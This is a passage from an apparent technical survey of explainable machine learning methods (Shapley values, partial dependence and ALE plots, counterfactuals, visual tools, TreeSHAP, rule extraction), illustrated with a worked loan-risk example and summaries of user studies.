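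The main argument for conditional values is that marginal ones depend on cases that hardly ever occur. In computing v(M), the marginal version gives applicants with low debt a weight of one half, though they make up only a fifth of those who have missed a payment. If two features are more closely linked, such as age and years of work, some combinations will be impossible. The model never trained on such cases, so its output for them may be arbitrary.

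A dishonest owner can exploit this. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack, devised by Slack and colleagues, in which a model discriminates on realistic inputs but not on the unrealistic ones that LIME and KernelSHAP generate, so the explanations don't show the discrimination. A real applicant has little reason to care about the model's output for an impossible applicant, though defenders of marginal values can fairly say that this output is still a fact about the model.

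In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee argue that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose. They trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value. They then replaced up to ten of the features, in that order, with the population average. The predicted odds of default fell much further with the marginal ranking. In a second experiment, they used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The conditional ranking found more of the 40, because the model used only a few genes from each correlated group and conditional values spread the credit to the others.

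The loan experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. For a linear model with coefficients β, the marginal Shapley value of a feature is β × (the applicant's value − the average), which is the change in the model's output when the feature moves to its average, so the marginal ranking was almost certain to do better. The test also assumes that applicants can change one feature without changing others related to it. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* also includes a variation on the gene experiment in which elastic net regression spreads the credit by itself, so a researcher looking for causes may be able to fix the problem by changing the model.

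Conditional Shapley values can credit features that the model doesn't use, and both sides cite this as an argument. Chen and colleagues predicted deaths among 25,535 people in a US health survey from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not in the model but still received conditional credit, because it is correlated with features that were. Chen and colleagues consider this useful for finding models that depend on a forbidden feature through its proxies. Sundararajan and Najmi worry that an auditor could see the credit and wrongly conclude that the model uses the feature. An auditor who must establish whether a bank's model uses a particular field needs marginal values. Conditional values may help show whether decisions depend indirectly on gender or race, though Chen and colleagues admit that a plain correlation analysis can find proxies too.

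*Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) objects to the preference for being "true to the model" for a different reason, which is that it separates a model from the people an organisation uses it on. This objection is reasonable when the aim is to assess a model's social effects, but weaker when a programmer is looking for a bug.

Conditional values are also hard to estimate. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that averaging over matching patients in the data can fail. If every measurement is unique to one patient, any single feature identifies that patient, so whichever feature is added first gets all the credit and every feature ends up with the same value. Adding a tiny amount of noise to their diabetes data, which had ten features and 442 patients, was enough to cause this. Averaging over similar patients avoids the problem, but the values then depend on how similar the patients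 have to be.

Perhaps for this reason, marginal values are more widely used in practice than conditional ones. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) calls them the most common choice, and according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) they are the default in recent versions of TreeSHAP, the standard Shapley software for tree ensembles. Sarpong and Commey also recommend them as the default for tabular data, and recommend discussing conditional values when features are structurally related. *Null importance* (2026) stresses that the meaning of a zero value depends entirely on the value function.

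### Estimating the values

A model with d features has 2^d coalitions, which is about a million for 20 features and a billion for 30. Each coalition's marginal value is an average over the people in the reference group, so with 1,000 people, an exact calculation for 20 features would take about a billion runs of the model. One alternative is to sample random orders of arrival and average the contributions, but halving the error takes four times as many orders.

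KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, gets the values from a regression instead. It describes each coalition by a row of ones and zeros for present and absent features, and fits a linear model to v with the weights

weight of S = (d − 1) / [ (number of coalitions of size |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|) ]

The weight is infinite for the empty and full coalitions, so the fit has to match v exactly at both. Among the rest, the smallest and largest coalitions have the most weight; with ten features, a coalition of one or nine has 70 times the weight of a coalition of five. LIME's weights, in contrast, only fall as more features go missing.

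For the loan applicant, the marginal fit must equal 36 for the empty coalition and 70 for the full one, so the two coefficients must add up to 34. The other two coalitions have equal weight and, taken individually, would give coefficients of 50 − 36 = 14 and 40 − 36 = 4. These add up to 16 less than 34, so least squares adds 8 to each, giving 22 and 12. Lundberg and Lee proved that the regression returns the Shapley values for any number of features if it includes every coalition. In practice, KernelSHAP estimates them from a sample of coalitions.

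KernelSHAP is therefore a surrogate method too, but its coefficients can be exact even when the surrogate fits poorly. The fitted line gives 58 for the missed payment alone, where v(M) is 50, and is also 8 points too high for the debt alone, yet both coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. But when KernelSHAP uses only a sample of coalitions, a poor fit makes the estimate less certain. Several newer methods try to reduce the estimation error with a more flexible surrogate.

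*PolySHAP* (2026) adds products of features to KernelSHAP's regression, which makes the estimates more accurate. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) fits boosted trees to the value function, computes the trees' Shapley values exactly, and then estimates a correction from the trees' errors. In tests on eight datasets, this method's error was up to 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP's. The trees need enough samples to learn from, and KernelSHAP was still more accurate when there were very few.

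In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to interactions, which assign numbers to combinations of features. The loan applicant's two problems have an interaction of 70 − 30 − 10 + 10 = 40 points, measured against someone with neither problem. Ordinary Shapley values split this effect equally between the two. Their method had lower error than its main competitors across 54 datasets. The correction step reliably improved estimates for single features but could worsen them for combinations, and they advise using it mainly with fewer than 30 features.

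Other methods save work by choosing carefully which coalitions to evaluate. Shapley values depend only on the differences in value between each coalition and its complement, which contains all the remaining features. In the marginal version of the loan example, v(both) − v(none) = 34 and v(M) − v(D) = 10, so the Shapley values are (34 + 10)/2 = 22 for M and (34 − 10)/2 = 12 for D. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) models these differences statistically and repeatedly chooses the pair of coalitions that is expected to reduce the remaining uncertainty most. An earlier version of this approach could take hours or days, and ShapleyOG cuts the extra computation by a factor of up to 1,634. It beats methods that fix their sampling plan in advance once a single evaluation takes about a tenth of a second and a few thousand evaluations are enough. For faster models, the planning may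 take more time than it saves.

*QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) computes Shapley values without sampling for models that are sums of products, such as the loan rule. Suppose absent features are set to 0 and every feature other than the debt is present with probability t. The debt then adds 40t on average through the 40MD term. Averaging over all t from 0 to 1 gives 20, the debt's Shapley value, without listing any coalitions. With d features, the same calculation needs at most about d/2 values of t. For a survival model with 396,065 features, an exact explanation took about five minutes on a graphics processor, and one with a guaranteed error below a millionth took 0.36 seconds.

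These are large gains, but researchers still have to choose a value function, whichever estimator they use. Even when calculated exactly, the debt's share is 12 points with one value function and 15 with another.

### Reporting the choices behind an attribution

In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a checklist of ten items that a paper should report with any feature attribution. They argue that a Shapley value without a stated value function is an underdetermined quantity. The checklist also covers methods such as Integrated Gradients, which follows a path from a baseline to the input. Applied to the loan applicant's marginal values of 22 and 12, it might look like this:

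| What to report | Loan applicant |
|---|---|
| Model and output | The loan rule; default risk in percent for one applicant |
| Features and display | Two yes-or-no features; signed percentage points |
| Baseline or reference group | All applicants |
| Value function | Marginal |
| Coalitions or path | All four coalitions |
| Axioms satisfied | Efficiency, symmetry, dummy and linearity |
| Approximation and randomness | None; the calculation is exact |
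| Sanity check | Randomising the model's coefficients should change the values |
| Faithfulness or stability | Removing either feature lowers v by 8 points more than its Shapley value |
| Known weaknesses | The features are correlated (0.6), so rare applicants count for too much |

Sarpong and Commey's list is a proposal, not an agreed standard. Authors can still choose an unsuitable value function as long as they name it, and a full report would be far too long for a loan applicant. For Shapley values, the entries for the reference group and the value function matter most. A reader cannot work out the value function from the numbers alone, because 22 and 12 add up to the same 34 points as 19 and 15.

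## Visual analytics: plotting and probing a model's behaviour

*Using Visual Analytics to Interpret Predictive Machine Learning Models* (Krause, Perer and Bertini, 2016) divides the interactive graphics of visual analytics into those that show a model's structure and those that show its behaviour. Only displays of behaviour are model-agnostic. A drawing of the loan tree shows structure, so it would be no use for the network version of the rule, whereas a chart of the predicted risk for each type of applicant looks the same for every version.

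Krause and colleagues think such displays cast doubt on the common belief that making a model interpretable means making it less accurate, because analysts can keep their most accurate model and study what it does. They describe their evidence for this as anecdotal. Like a surrogate, a display of behaviour does not show how the model arrives at its output.

### Plotting one feature at a time

A partial dependence plot shows the model's average prediction at each value of a feature. To draw one for debt, an analyst sets every applicant's debt to low, leaves their other features alone, runs the model and averages the predictions. The analyst then does the same with high debt. In general,

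PD(v) = (1/N) × Σ f(case i with the feature set to v)

where f is the model and N is the number of cases. Half of the loan applicants have missed a payment, so partial dependence is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 30 = 20 at low debt and 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 70 = 40 at high debt. The rise of 20 points is the average effect of high debt.

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) introduced individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*. ICE curves show a separate line for each case, and the partial dependence plot is the average of these lines. The line is flat at 10 for applicants without a missed payment and rises from 30 to 70 for those with one.

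A partial dependence plot can hide a feature's effect because it averages over cases. Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases in which one feature raised the outcome for about half and lowered it equally steeply for the rest, then fitted boosted trees to them. The partial dependence plot was nearly flat, as if the feature didn't matter, while the ICE curves for individual cases clearly rose or fell.

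Curves that start at different heights are hard to compare, so an analyst can centre them by subtracting each curve's value at a chosen starting point. Both loan curves then start at 0, and they end at 0 and 40. If a feature doesn't interact with any other, all its centred curves coincide, so any spread is a sign of interaction. Goldstein and colleagues found such a spread in a random forest that predicted house prices in Boston. Predicted prices tended to rise with the age of the homes in areas where homes had many rooms, and to fall with age elsewhere.

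With thousands of cases, the curves overlap and become hard to read. *VINE* (2019) groups similar curves. *FINCH* (2025) is a tool for studying interactions among more than two features.

### Plots that depend on rare cases

Like marginal Shapley values, partial dependence can give too much weight to rare combinations of features. At low debt, applicants with a missed payment get half the weight in the plot, but they make up only 20% of applicants with low debt. The average prediction for applicants with low debt is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 14. For those with high debt, the same calculation gives 58.

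| Display | Low debt | High debt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| ICE curve, no missed payment | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| ICE curve, missed payment | 30 | 70 | 40 |
| Averages actually observed | 14 | 58 | 44 |

The choice between the 40 and the 58 is the one between marginal and conditional Shapley values.

The observed averages are a poor measure of debt's effect in the model. They differ by 44 points, which is more than the effect of debt on any applicant. Only 32 of those points come from debt, and the other 12 arise because people with high debt have missed payments more often. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) compares this error to leaving a relevant variable out of a regression.

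Apley's alternative is the accumulated local effects (ALE) plot. The analyst cuts the feature's range into short intervals, takes the cases that fall in each interval, and moves each of them from the interval's lower end to its upper end. The changes in the prediction are averaged within each interval and added up from left to right:

ALE(x) = Σ over intervals up to x of the average of [f(case at upper end) − f(case at lower end)]

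A final step shifts the curve so its average is zero. Each case's debt changes only slightly, so the model rarely receives unrealistic combinations of values. Taking differences within the same case also keeps the effect of missed payments from being counted as part of the effect of debt.

With only two levels of debt there is one interval, and the ALE plot rises by the same 20 points as partial dependence. The plots would differ if debt ran from 0 to 1, with half of the applicants in each half of the range, and 20% of the lower half and 80% of the upper half had missed a payment. Partial dependence would be a straight line that rises by 10 points in each half. An ALE plot with two intervals would rise by 20 × 0.2 = 4 points and then by 20 × 0.8 = 16. The ALE curve steepens only because more of the people in the upper half have missed a payment. The effect of debt is constant for any given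 applicant, though a reader might conclude from the plot that the model reacts more strongly to debt once debt is high. Apley concedes that when features are correlated and interact strongly, it is unclear which plot is more meaningful, or whether single-feature effects mean much at all.

ALE plots have a clearer advantage when features are correlated but do not interact. Apley generated 200 cases from the formula x₁ + x₂², with the two features almost equal in every case, and fitted a tree with 100 leaves. Partial dependence was far off at low values because it relied on predictions for combinations missing from the training data. The ALE plots were close to the true effects, both for the tree and for neural networks trained on 50 such datasets. For the networks, partial dependence was often too inaccurate to be useful. ALE plots also need only two model runs per case, however many intervals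 there are, while a partial dependence plot with 50 points needs 50.

### The smallest change that flips a decision

Instead of plotting a whole range, a person can edit one case and run the model again, which is called what-if probing. A counterfactual explanation reverses the procedure by starting from the desired outcome. It is the changed case x′ that solves

minimise distance(x, x′), subject to decision(x′) ≠ decision(x)

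If the bank refuses everyone with a risk above 50%, the applicant with both problems has two counterfactual explanations that each change one feature. With low debt the risk would be 30%, and without the missed payment it would be 10%. The applicant can only act on the debt, since nobody can undo a missed payment. If the cut-off were 20%, lowering the debt would not be enough, and the applicant could not use the only one-feature counterfactual left. The counterfactual an analyst gives therefore depends on how they measure distance and which changes they allow.

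The What-If Tool, an open-source program from Google, looks for counterfactuals among real cases by finding the most similar case in the data that received the other decision (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019, *The What-If Tool*). For a numerical feature, the distance between two cases is the difference in their values divided by the feature's standard deviation. For a categorical feature, it is zero if the values match, and otherwise the probability that two random cases share a value. By default, the tool adds up these distances. The person with only a missed payment and the person with only high debt are both at a distance of 0.5 from the loan applicant. A real case is at least possible, but it may differ from the original in more ways than the change in decision requires.

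### Four systems in use

Krause and colleagues developed Prospector for models that predict disease from health records. It presents partial dependence as an interactive display. Each feature has a bar whose colours show the predicted risk at every value, with a circle at the patient's own value. The user can drag the circle and watch the prediction change. The user can also sort the features by how much changing them would alter the risk, and Prospector then marks a suggested new value on each bar.

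One of its plots showed that the predicted risk, which should have risen with blood glucose, dipped sharply at the average value. A histogram under the plot showed that most patients had exactly this value. Somebody had filled in missing measurements with the average, and the model had learned that this value usually meant glucose had not been measured.

The What-If Tool combines several displays, and Wexler and colleagues demonstrate it on 500 people from US census data. A neural network and a linear model both predict whether each person earns at least $50,000 a year. Each person appears as a dot positioned by the two models' scores, and the user picks someone on whom the models disagree. The network gives this person a score of 0.336. When the user raises the person's capital gains from $3,411 to $20,000, the score rises to 0.991. Yet the most similar person whom the network puts in the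 high-income group has no capital gains. A partial dependence plot explains both results by showing that the network gives lower scores for small gains than for either large gains or none.

A researcher at a large technology company also used the tool to find a bug affecting a model already in use. After loading 2,000 cases, the researcher noticed that the plot for one supposedly important feature was completely flat, because a fault in the code had kept that feature from reaching the model.

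Other systems draw a surrogate. *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (Yuan, Barr and colleagues, 2022) describes SuRE, which presents the model's behaviour as if-then rules. The user sets a minimum fidelity, the minimum number of cases per rule, the maximum number of conditions, and how finely to divide each feature. SuRE then extracts rules from a random forest that imitates the model, and draws them as a tree with one column per feature and one row per added condition. Larger squares cover more cases, colours show the outcomes, and shading shows the model's errors. For the loan model with a cut-off of 50%, a square for "missed payment" would cover half of the applicants, of whom 80% are refused. The debt column would have two squares below it, one with only refusals and the other with only acceptances.

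Yuan and colleagues watched seven practitioners from a bank use SuRE on a loan model, in sessions of 90 to 120 minutes. The participants almost never reasoned about more than two conditions at once, even though longer rules were on the screen. They often wanted to change a rule's threshold to see what happened, which SuRE did not allow.

These habits influenced DeforestVis, whose surrogate consists of trees with a single split, called stumps. As Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues (2023) explain in *DeforestVis*, each new stump concentrates on the cases that earlier ones got wrong, and its vote has the weight

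α = log((1 − error rate) / error rate)

A stump that is right half the time has no weight in the vote. The user adds stumps until fidelity is good enough, and can change a threshold in the surrogate to see which cases the change affects. Stumps suit people who think about one feature at a time, but they can hide interactions such as the one in the loan rule.

### Do the displays help people understand a model?

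The easiest thing to test about a display is whether people can read it correctly. Yuan and colleagues taught 24 students to read SuRE's tree and asked them ten questions about it. At least 22 students answered each question correctly. This shows that the tree is readable, but it doesn't show that its readers understand the model.

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) ran a harder test in *Interpreting Interpretability*. They gave 11 data scientists a model of people's incomes and hid several errors in its data. Six participants had plots from a generalized additive model, which adds up one curve per feature, and five had SHAP plots of boosted trees. For one error, the researchers replaced the age of 10% of the high earners with 38, which made the predictions spike at that age. Only four of the 11 participants noticed this error, three noticed that two features held the same information, and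 one noticed duplicate job categories. In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, few could accurately describe what the plots showed, and many trusted the tools too much.

A later experiment included a group without any such tools. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) asked 119 machine-learning practitioners five multiple-choice questions about similar income data and a model trained on it.

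| Group | Minutes spent | Correct answers | Reported effort (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interpretability tool | 19.7 | 59% | 4.2 |
| Additive-model plots | 3.9 | 44% | 3.3 |
| SHAP plots | 4.6 | 42% | 3.5 |
| Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard | 3.3 | 41% | 4.5 |
| What-If Tool | 4.6 | 42% | 4.7 |

Two of the five options for each question counted as correct, so random guessing would have scored 40%, and the groups with tools barely did better. They often chose a wrong answer that looked obvious from the plot, rather than guessing. The group without tools was the most accurate but less confident in its answers. The interactive tools were no better than static plots, and people found them harder to use.

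Part of the difference may be due to effort. People without tools had to find or write code to examine the model and spent at least four times as long on the questions. The experiment cannot show how well the other groups would have done if they had also taken 20 minutes.

Spending more time with explanations does not guarantee better decisions. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), 306 people judged ten loan applications with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. They first decided alone, then saw the AI's advice and could change their minds. One group also had a dashboard with partial dependence plots, Shapley values, counterfactuals, what-if probing and a path through a decision tree. That group spent 34 minutes on the study, while the group that got only the advice spent 22.

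The dashboard raised participants' agreement with the AI from 74% to 86%. Their accuracy rose only from 62% to 65%, which was not statistically significant. When participants were initially right and the AI was wrong, those without the dashboard kept their correct answer 57% of the time, and those with it only 29%. Dashboard users also rated the AI as more understandable and predictable. Most participants had no background in machine learning, so the result may not apply to specialists.

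Evidence on whether expertise helps is mixed. In the 2020 study, experienced data scientists were less inclined to approve a model whose explanations made no sense. In the 2024 experiment, prior experience did not seem to keep people from settling for plausible wrong answers. For *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) observed and interviewed 23 data scientists. They found that curiosity drove how novices used interpretability tools, while experts were more concerned with efficiency and caution.

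### Language models

What-if probing is easier to apply to language models than partial dependence plots, which need a feature that has a value in every case. Free text has no such features, but an analyst can still change "one missed payment" to "no missed payments" in an application letter, run the model again and compare the answers. If the answers vary from run to run, the analyst has to run both versions several times to separate the effect of the edit from chance.

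A language model can also guide people through displays of another model. He and colleagues gave one group in their loan experiment a chat assistant based on GPT-4. Participants asked it questions in their own words, and it chose among the dashboard's five methods and explained the results in fluent text. This group spent 62 minutes on the study and reached an accuracy of 63%, about the same as the others. But when participants in this group were initially right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer only 11% of the time. They were also worse than dashboard users at naming the features that most affected the model's predictions. He and colleagues suspect that the fluent answers made people overestimate how well they understood the model.

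## Methods for tree ensembles

Surrogates, Shapley values and partial dependence plots need only a model's inputs and outputs. Someone with access to a tree ensemble's internals can also see which feature each split tests, where the cut-off lies and how many training cases went each way.

Methods that use these records have many potential users. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, call tree-based models the most popular non-linear models in use, and found that boosted trees predicted better than neural networks and linear models on all three of their medical datasets. Lenders also use tree-based models. US law requires them to tell rejected applicants the main factors in the decision, as Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues explain in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023).

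A bank could store the loan rule in either of two trees. The payment-first tree checks for a missed payment and tests debt only for applicants who have one, so it has three leaves. The debt-first tree checks debt and then has to test for a missed payment on both branches, which gives it four leaves. Both trees give every applicant the same prediction. An algorithm that always takes the best available split would grow the payment-first tree, but a random forest usually considers only a random selection of features at each split, so it would probably contain trees of both kinds.

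### Importance scores

A good split leaves the resulting groups more uniform. Impurity importance credits each split's improvement to the feature it tests, and adds up the credit over all the trees. When the predictions are numbers, the improvement is a reduction in variance:

reduction = share of cases at the split × (variance before − average variance after)

The loan predictions have a variance of 804. In the payment-first tree, the first split separates a group that averages 10 from one that averages 62, which removes 676 of the 804. The debt split removes the other 128. In the debt-first tree, the first split separates groups that average 14 and 58. This removes 484 and leaves 320 for the splits on missed payments.

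| Tree | Missed payment | High debt |
|---|---|---|
| Payment-first | 676 (84%) | 128 (16%) |
| Debt-first | 320 (40%) | 484 (60%) |

Which of the two features looks more important depends on which one the tree tests first. The two tend to occur together, so the feature tested first also gets credit for some of the other's effect.

With independent features, the bias can instead favor the feature tested later. Suppose a model outputs 1 only when two independent features are both present, and each is present half the time. Their roles are identical, but the feature tested first gets a third of the importance and the other gets two thirds. Lundberg and colleagues attribute this kind of inconsistency to using only the order in which the tree tests the features. They point out that this is a particular problem because the learning algorithm probably put the most useful features at the top.

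Impurity importance also tends to favour features with many possible cut-offs. A yes-or-no feature can split the data in only one way, but an account number with a thousand different values can split it in 999, and one of those splits may look good by luck. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) describes tree-growing methods that reduce this bias by choosing the feature with a statistical test before looking for a cut-off.

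Permutation importance gives both loan trees the same scores because it uses only their predictions. Suppose the model's predicted risks are exactly right, so its error is zero before an analyst shuffles a column. Shuffling the missed payments changes the entry for half the applicants. Their predictions change by 20 points if they have low debt and by 60 if they have high debt, so the mean squared error rises to ½ × (½ × 20² + ½ × 60²) = 1,000. Shuffling the debts instead raises it to only ½ × ½ × 40² = 400.

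Permutation also has biases. Shuffling breaks the link between the features, so people with exactly one problem go from 20% of the data to 50%, and the scores depend heavily on how the model treats those people. Duplicate columns can also lower the scores. If half the trees in a forest used the missed payment and the other half used an identical copy of it, shuffling one column would move the forest's prediction only half as far. The error would rise by 250 instead of 1,000, and an analyst could easily underrate both columns.

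### TreeSHAP and the order of the splits

Importance scores describe a whole model. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced TreeSHAP, the standard tool for explaining single predictions, which calculates Shapley values. The original version, called path-dependent, follows the applicant's branch at each split where the feature is known, and otherwise follows both branches and averages the results, weighted by the number of training cases that went each way.

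Take the applicant with both problems and the payment-first tree. If only the missed payment is known, TreeSHAP follows that branch and averages over debt, so v(M) = 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 70 = 62. If only the debt is known, it has to follow both branches of the payment split, so v(D) = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 70 = 40. This gives

missed payment = ½ × [(62 − 36) + (70 − 40)] = 28

high debt = ½ × [(40 − 36) + (70 − 62)] = 6

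In the debt-first tree, v(M) = 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 70 = 50 and v(D) = 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 70 = 58. Now

missed payment = ½ × [(50 − 36) + (70 − 58)] = 13

high debt = ½ × [(58 − 36) + (70 − 50)] = 21

| Value function | v(M) | v(D) | Missed payment | High debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, payment-first tree | 62 | 40 | 28 | 6 |
| Path-dependent, debt-first tree | 50 | 58 | 13 | 21 |
| Marginal | 50 | 40 | 22 | 12 |
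| Conditional | 62 | 58 | 19 | 15 |

Each tree mixes the marginal and conditional value functions. Knowing the feature at the top narrows down the training cases that set the weights further down, as in the conditional version, but knowing the lower feature leaves the weights at the top unchanged, as in the marginal version. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) calls this the path dependency problem and traces it to an implicit assumption that the features in the splits are independent of the others. If missed payments and debt were independent, the two trees would give the same Shapley values, though their impurity importances would still differ.

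A bank that had to tell this applicant the main reason for refusal would name "missed payment" if it used the payment-first tree and "high debt" if it used the other, even though the trees make identical decisions. Filom and colleagues constructed a similar pair of trees that fit the data about equally well but have different top features for many inputs. More data would not solve the problem, because path-dependent values need not approach either the marginal or the conditional values. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) uses another pair of trees to prove that path-dependent values depend on a tree's structure.

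A model-specific method can therefore explain how a model is built as well as what it computes. This may suit an engineer comparing ways of growing trees, but the applicant has no interest in the order of the tests. Large ensembles probably weaken the effect somewhat. A forest that averaged the two loan trees would give 20.5 for the missed payment and 13.5 for the debt, halfway between the marginal and the conditional values.

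An older shortcut, due to Saabas, follows only the applicant's own path and credits each change in the average to the feature just tested. In the payment-first tree, the average goes from 36 to 62 to 70, which gives 26 for the missed payment and 8 for the debt. In the debt-first tree, it goes from 36 to 58 to 70, which gives 22 for the debt and 12 for the missed payment. The shortcut is a Shapley calculation that uses one order of arrival instead of all of them. Lundberg and colleagues proved that it gives the conditional Shapley values if the features are yes-or-no and the ensemble contains infinitely many fully grown random trees. The loan example has only two orders, so two trees are enough, and averaging their results gives exactly 19 for the missed payment and 15 for the debt.

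TreeSHAP's interventional version removes the dependence on tree structure. It compares the applicant with one background person at a time. At each split, it follows one branch if both people would take it, and both branches if they would go different ways. It then averages the results over all the background people. With the whole population as background, both loan trees give the marginal values, 22 and 12.

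The interventional version needs more computation as the number of background people grows, but a small sample makes the results less accurate. Lundberg and colleagues used 200 people, and the software's documentation recommends between 100 and 1,000. This version can also divide up a model's error instead of its prediction, which helped them find the features that were making a hospital's model worse over time.

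The SHAP software uses the interventional version by default, but *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) says the path-dependent version is the most widely used because it is so efficient. The boosting library XGBoost returns path-dependent values when a user asks for Shapley values. Readers of a TreeSHAP chart need to know which version produced it.

### How one pass replaces the coalitions

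TreeSHAP avoids going through every coalition by working leaf by leaf. A leaf contributes its prediction to v, multiplied by one factor for each feature tested on the way down. For a known feature, the factor is 1 if the applicant passes the test and 0 otherwise. For an unknown feature, it is the share of training cases that took that branch. Here are the three leaves of the payment-first tree, again for the applicant with both problems:

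| Leaf | v(none) | v(M) | v(D) | v(both) | Missed payment | High debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payment (10%) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| Missed payment, low debt (30%) | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | −4.5 |
| Both (70%) | 28 | 56 | 35 | 70 | 31.5 | 10.5 |
| Total | 36 | 62 | 40 | 70 | 28 | 6 |

A leaf adds nothing to the Shapley value of a feature that is not tested on the path to it, so the amount of computation depends mainly on the depth of the tree. The Shapley formula weights each coalition of features only by its size, so TreeSHAP can carry a short list down the tree with one running total for each size. It extends the list at every split. At a leaf, it removes the features from the totals one at a time to calculate each one's share.

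For T trees with at most L leaves and D levels, the running time is proportional to T × L × D². Checking every coalition of M features takes time proportional to T × L × M × 2^M. For 1,000 trees with 64 leaves, six levels and 20 features, that is about 2.3 million steps instead of 1.3 trillion, ignoring constant factors. Model-agnostic sampling is also slow. Lundberg and colleagues estimated that on their kidney-disease data, which had 333 features, it would have taken almost two days of processor time for ordinary explanations and more than three years for interactions between pairs of features.

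Several later algorithms are faster still. *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026) describes how Linear TreeSHAP, from 2022, treats the running totals as the coefficients of a polynomial, which reduces the D² in the running time to D. But rounding errors can become very large in big trees. Shapley values should add up to the prediction minus the average, but Mohammadi and colleagues found that Linear TreeSHAP missed this total by about 10 on synthetic trees with 10,000 leaves, and by about 700 on deeper trees with 100,000 leaves.

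Wettenstein and colleagues' algorithm, published in May 2026, avoids the coefficients by averaging over a probability p, as Mohammadi and colleagues do for sums of products. In the leaf for applicants with both problems, learning of the missed payment adds 28 + 7p if the debt is known with probability p. The average over p is 31.5, as in the table. In practice, eight values of p were enough to reach the computer's usual precision, even for very deep trees.

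On 12 XGBoost models, the new algorithm was between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on an ordinary processor, with a median of 3.84. The largest gain was on a model with 1,000 trees up to 52 levels deep, where the time to explain 1,000 cases fell from 8.3 seconds to 0.8. For pairs of features, it was up to 58 times as fast. It also remained numerically stable beyond 32 levels, where TreeSHAP did not. The developers have merged it into XGBoost for the release after version 3.2.0. But it calculates path-dependent values, so it still gives the two loan trees contradictory explanations.

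Marginal values can be just as quick to compute for some ensembles. The CatBoost library builds symmetric trees, which apply the same test at every branching point on a level, so a tree with eight levels uses at most eight features. Filom and colleagues derived a formula for the marginal Shapley values at each leaf of such a tree. A bank could calculate these values once, store them in a table, and explain each new decision by looking up one leaf per tree. The method takes its weights from the full training data, so it needs no background sample.

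Symmetric trees also reduce the computation needed to divide a model's overall fit among its features, an alternative to impurity importance. *qshap* (2026) divides the R-squared of boosted trees by the Shapley rule. All the cases in one leaf of a symmetric tree can share a calculation, and in the experiments dividing the fit took much less time than training the CatBoost model.

### Replacing the ensemble with something readable

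Unlike attribution, some methods compress the ensemble into a short list of rules or a single tree. *Interpreting Tree Ensembles with inTrees* (Deng, 2014) describes one such method, inTrees, which turns every path from the top of a tree to a leaf into an if-then rule. Each tree in a random forest is trained on only part of the data, so inTrees can assign each rule the most common outcome among all the training cases that satisfy it, instead of using the tree's own prediction.

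Many rules contain conditions that hardly matter. To find them, inTrees leaves out one condition at a time and calculates

decay = (error without the condition − error with it) / error with it

Deng's method removes a condition from a rule if the decay, which is the relative increase in error without that condition, is below a threshold such as 0.05. In Deng's example, a rule with three conditions has an error of 0.1. Removing the last condition would raise the error to 0.2, a decay of 1, so the method keeps it. Removing the middle condition would raise the error only to 0.104, a decay of 0.04, so the method removes it.

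inTrees then builds an ordered list from the remaining rules. At each step, it adds the rule with the lowest error and sets aside the cases that rule covers. If rules tie, it picks the one that covers more cases, then the shorter one. Suppose a forest predicts whether the bank will refuse an applicant, with the cut-off at 50%. inTrees shortens the rule "missed payment and low debt: accept" to "low debt: accept", since the bank accepts everyone with low debt. One possible final list is to accept anyone without a missed payment, then refuse anyone with a missed payment and high debt, then accept everyone else.

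In *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles*, Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko (2025) wanted small rule sets that still predict well. They used survey answers from about 4,000 Americans to predict household income. A single tree with four leaves had an R-squared of 0.28 on new data. An ensemble of 500 boosted trees reached 0.55, but writing them out would take 32,000 rules. The paper's method extracted ten rules with an R-squared of 0.50.

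It does this by solving a single optimisation problem across all the trees. It chooses where rules end and how much weight each one gets, minimising the squared error of the weighted sum plus a small penalty on large weights. A budget limits the number of rules or their total length. Stopping high up in a tree gives a short rule, so the method can keep mostly short rules and a few long ones. Earlier methods such as RuleFit could drop whole rules but not shorten them. Because the ten rules are fitted to people's actual incomes, they may disagree with the ensemble about a particular person, so they are perhaps better seen as a readable replacement for the ensemble than as an explanation of it.

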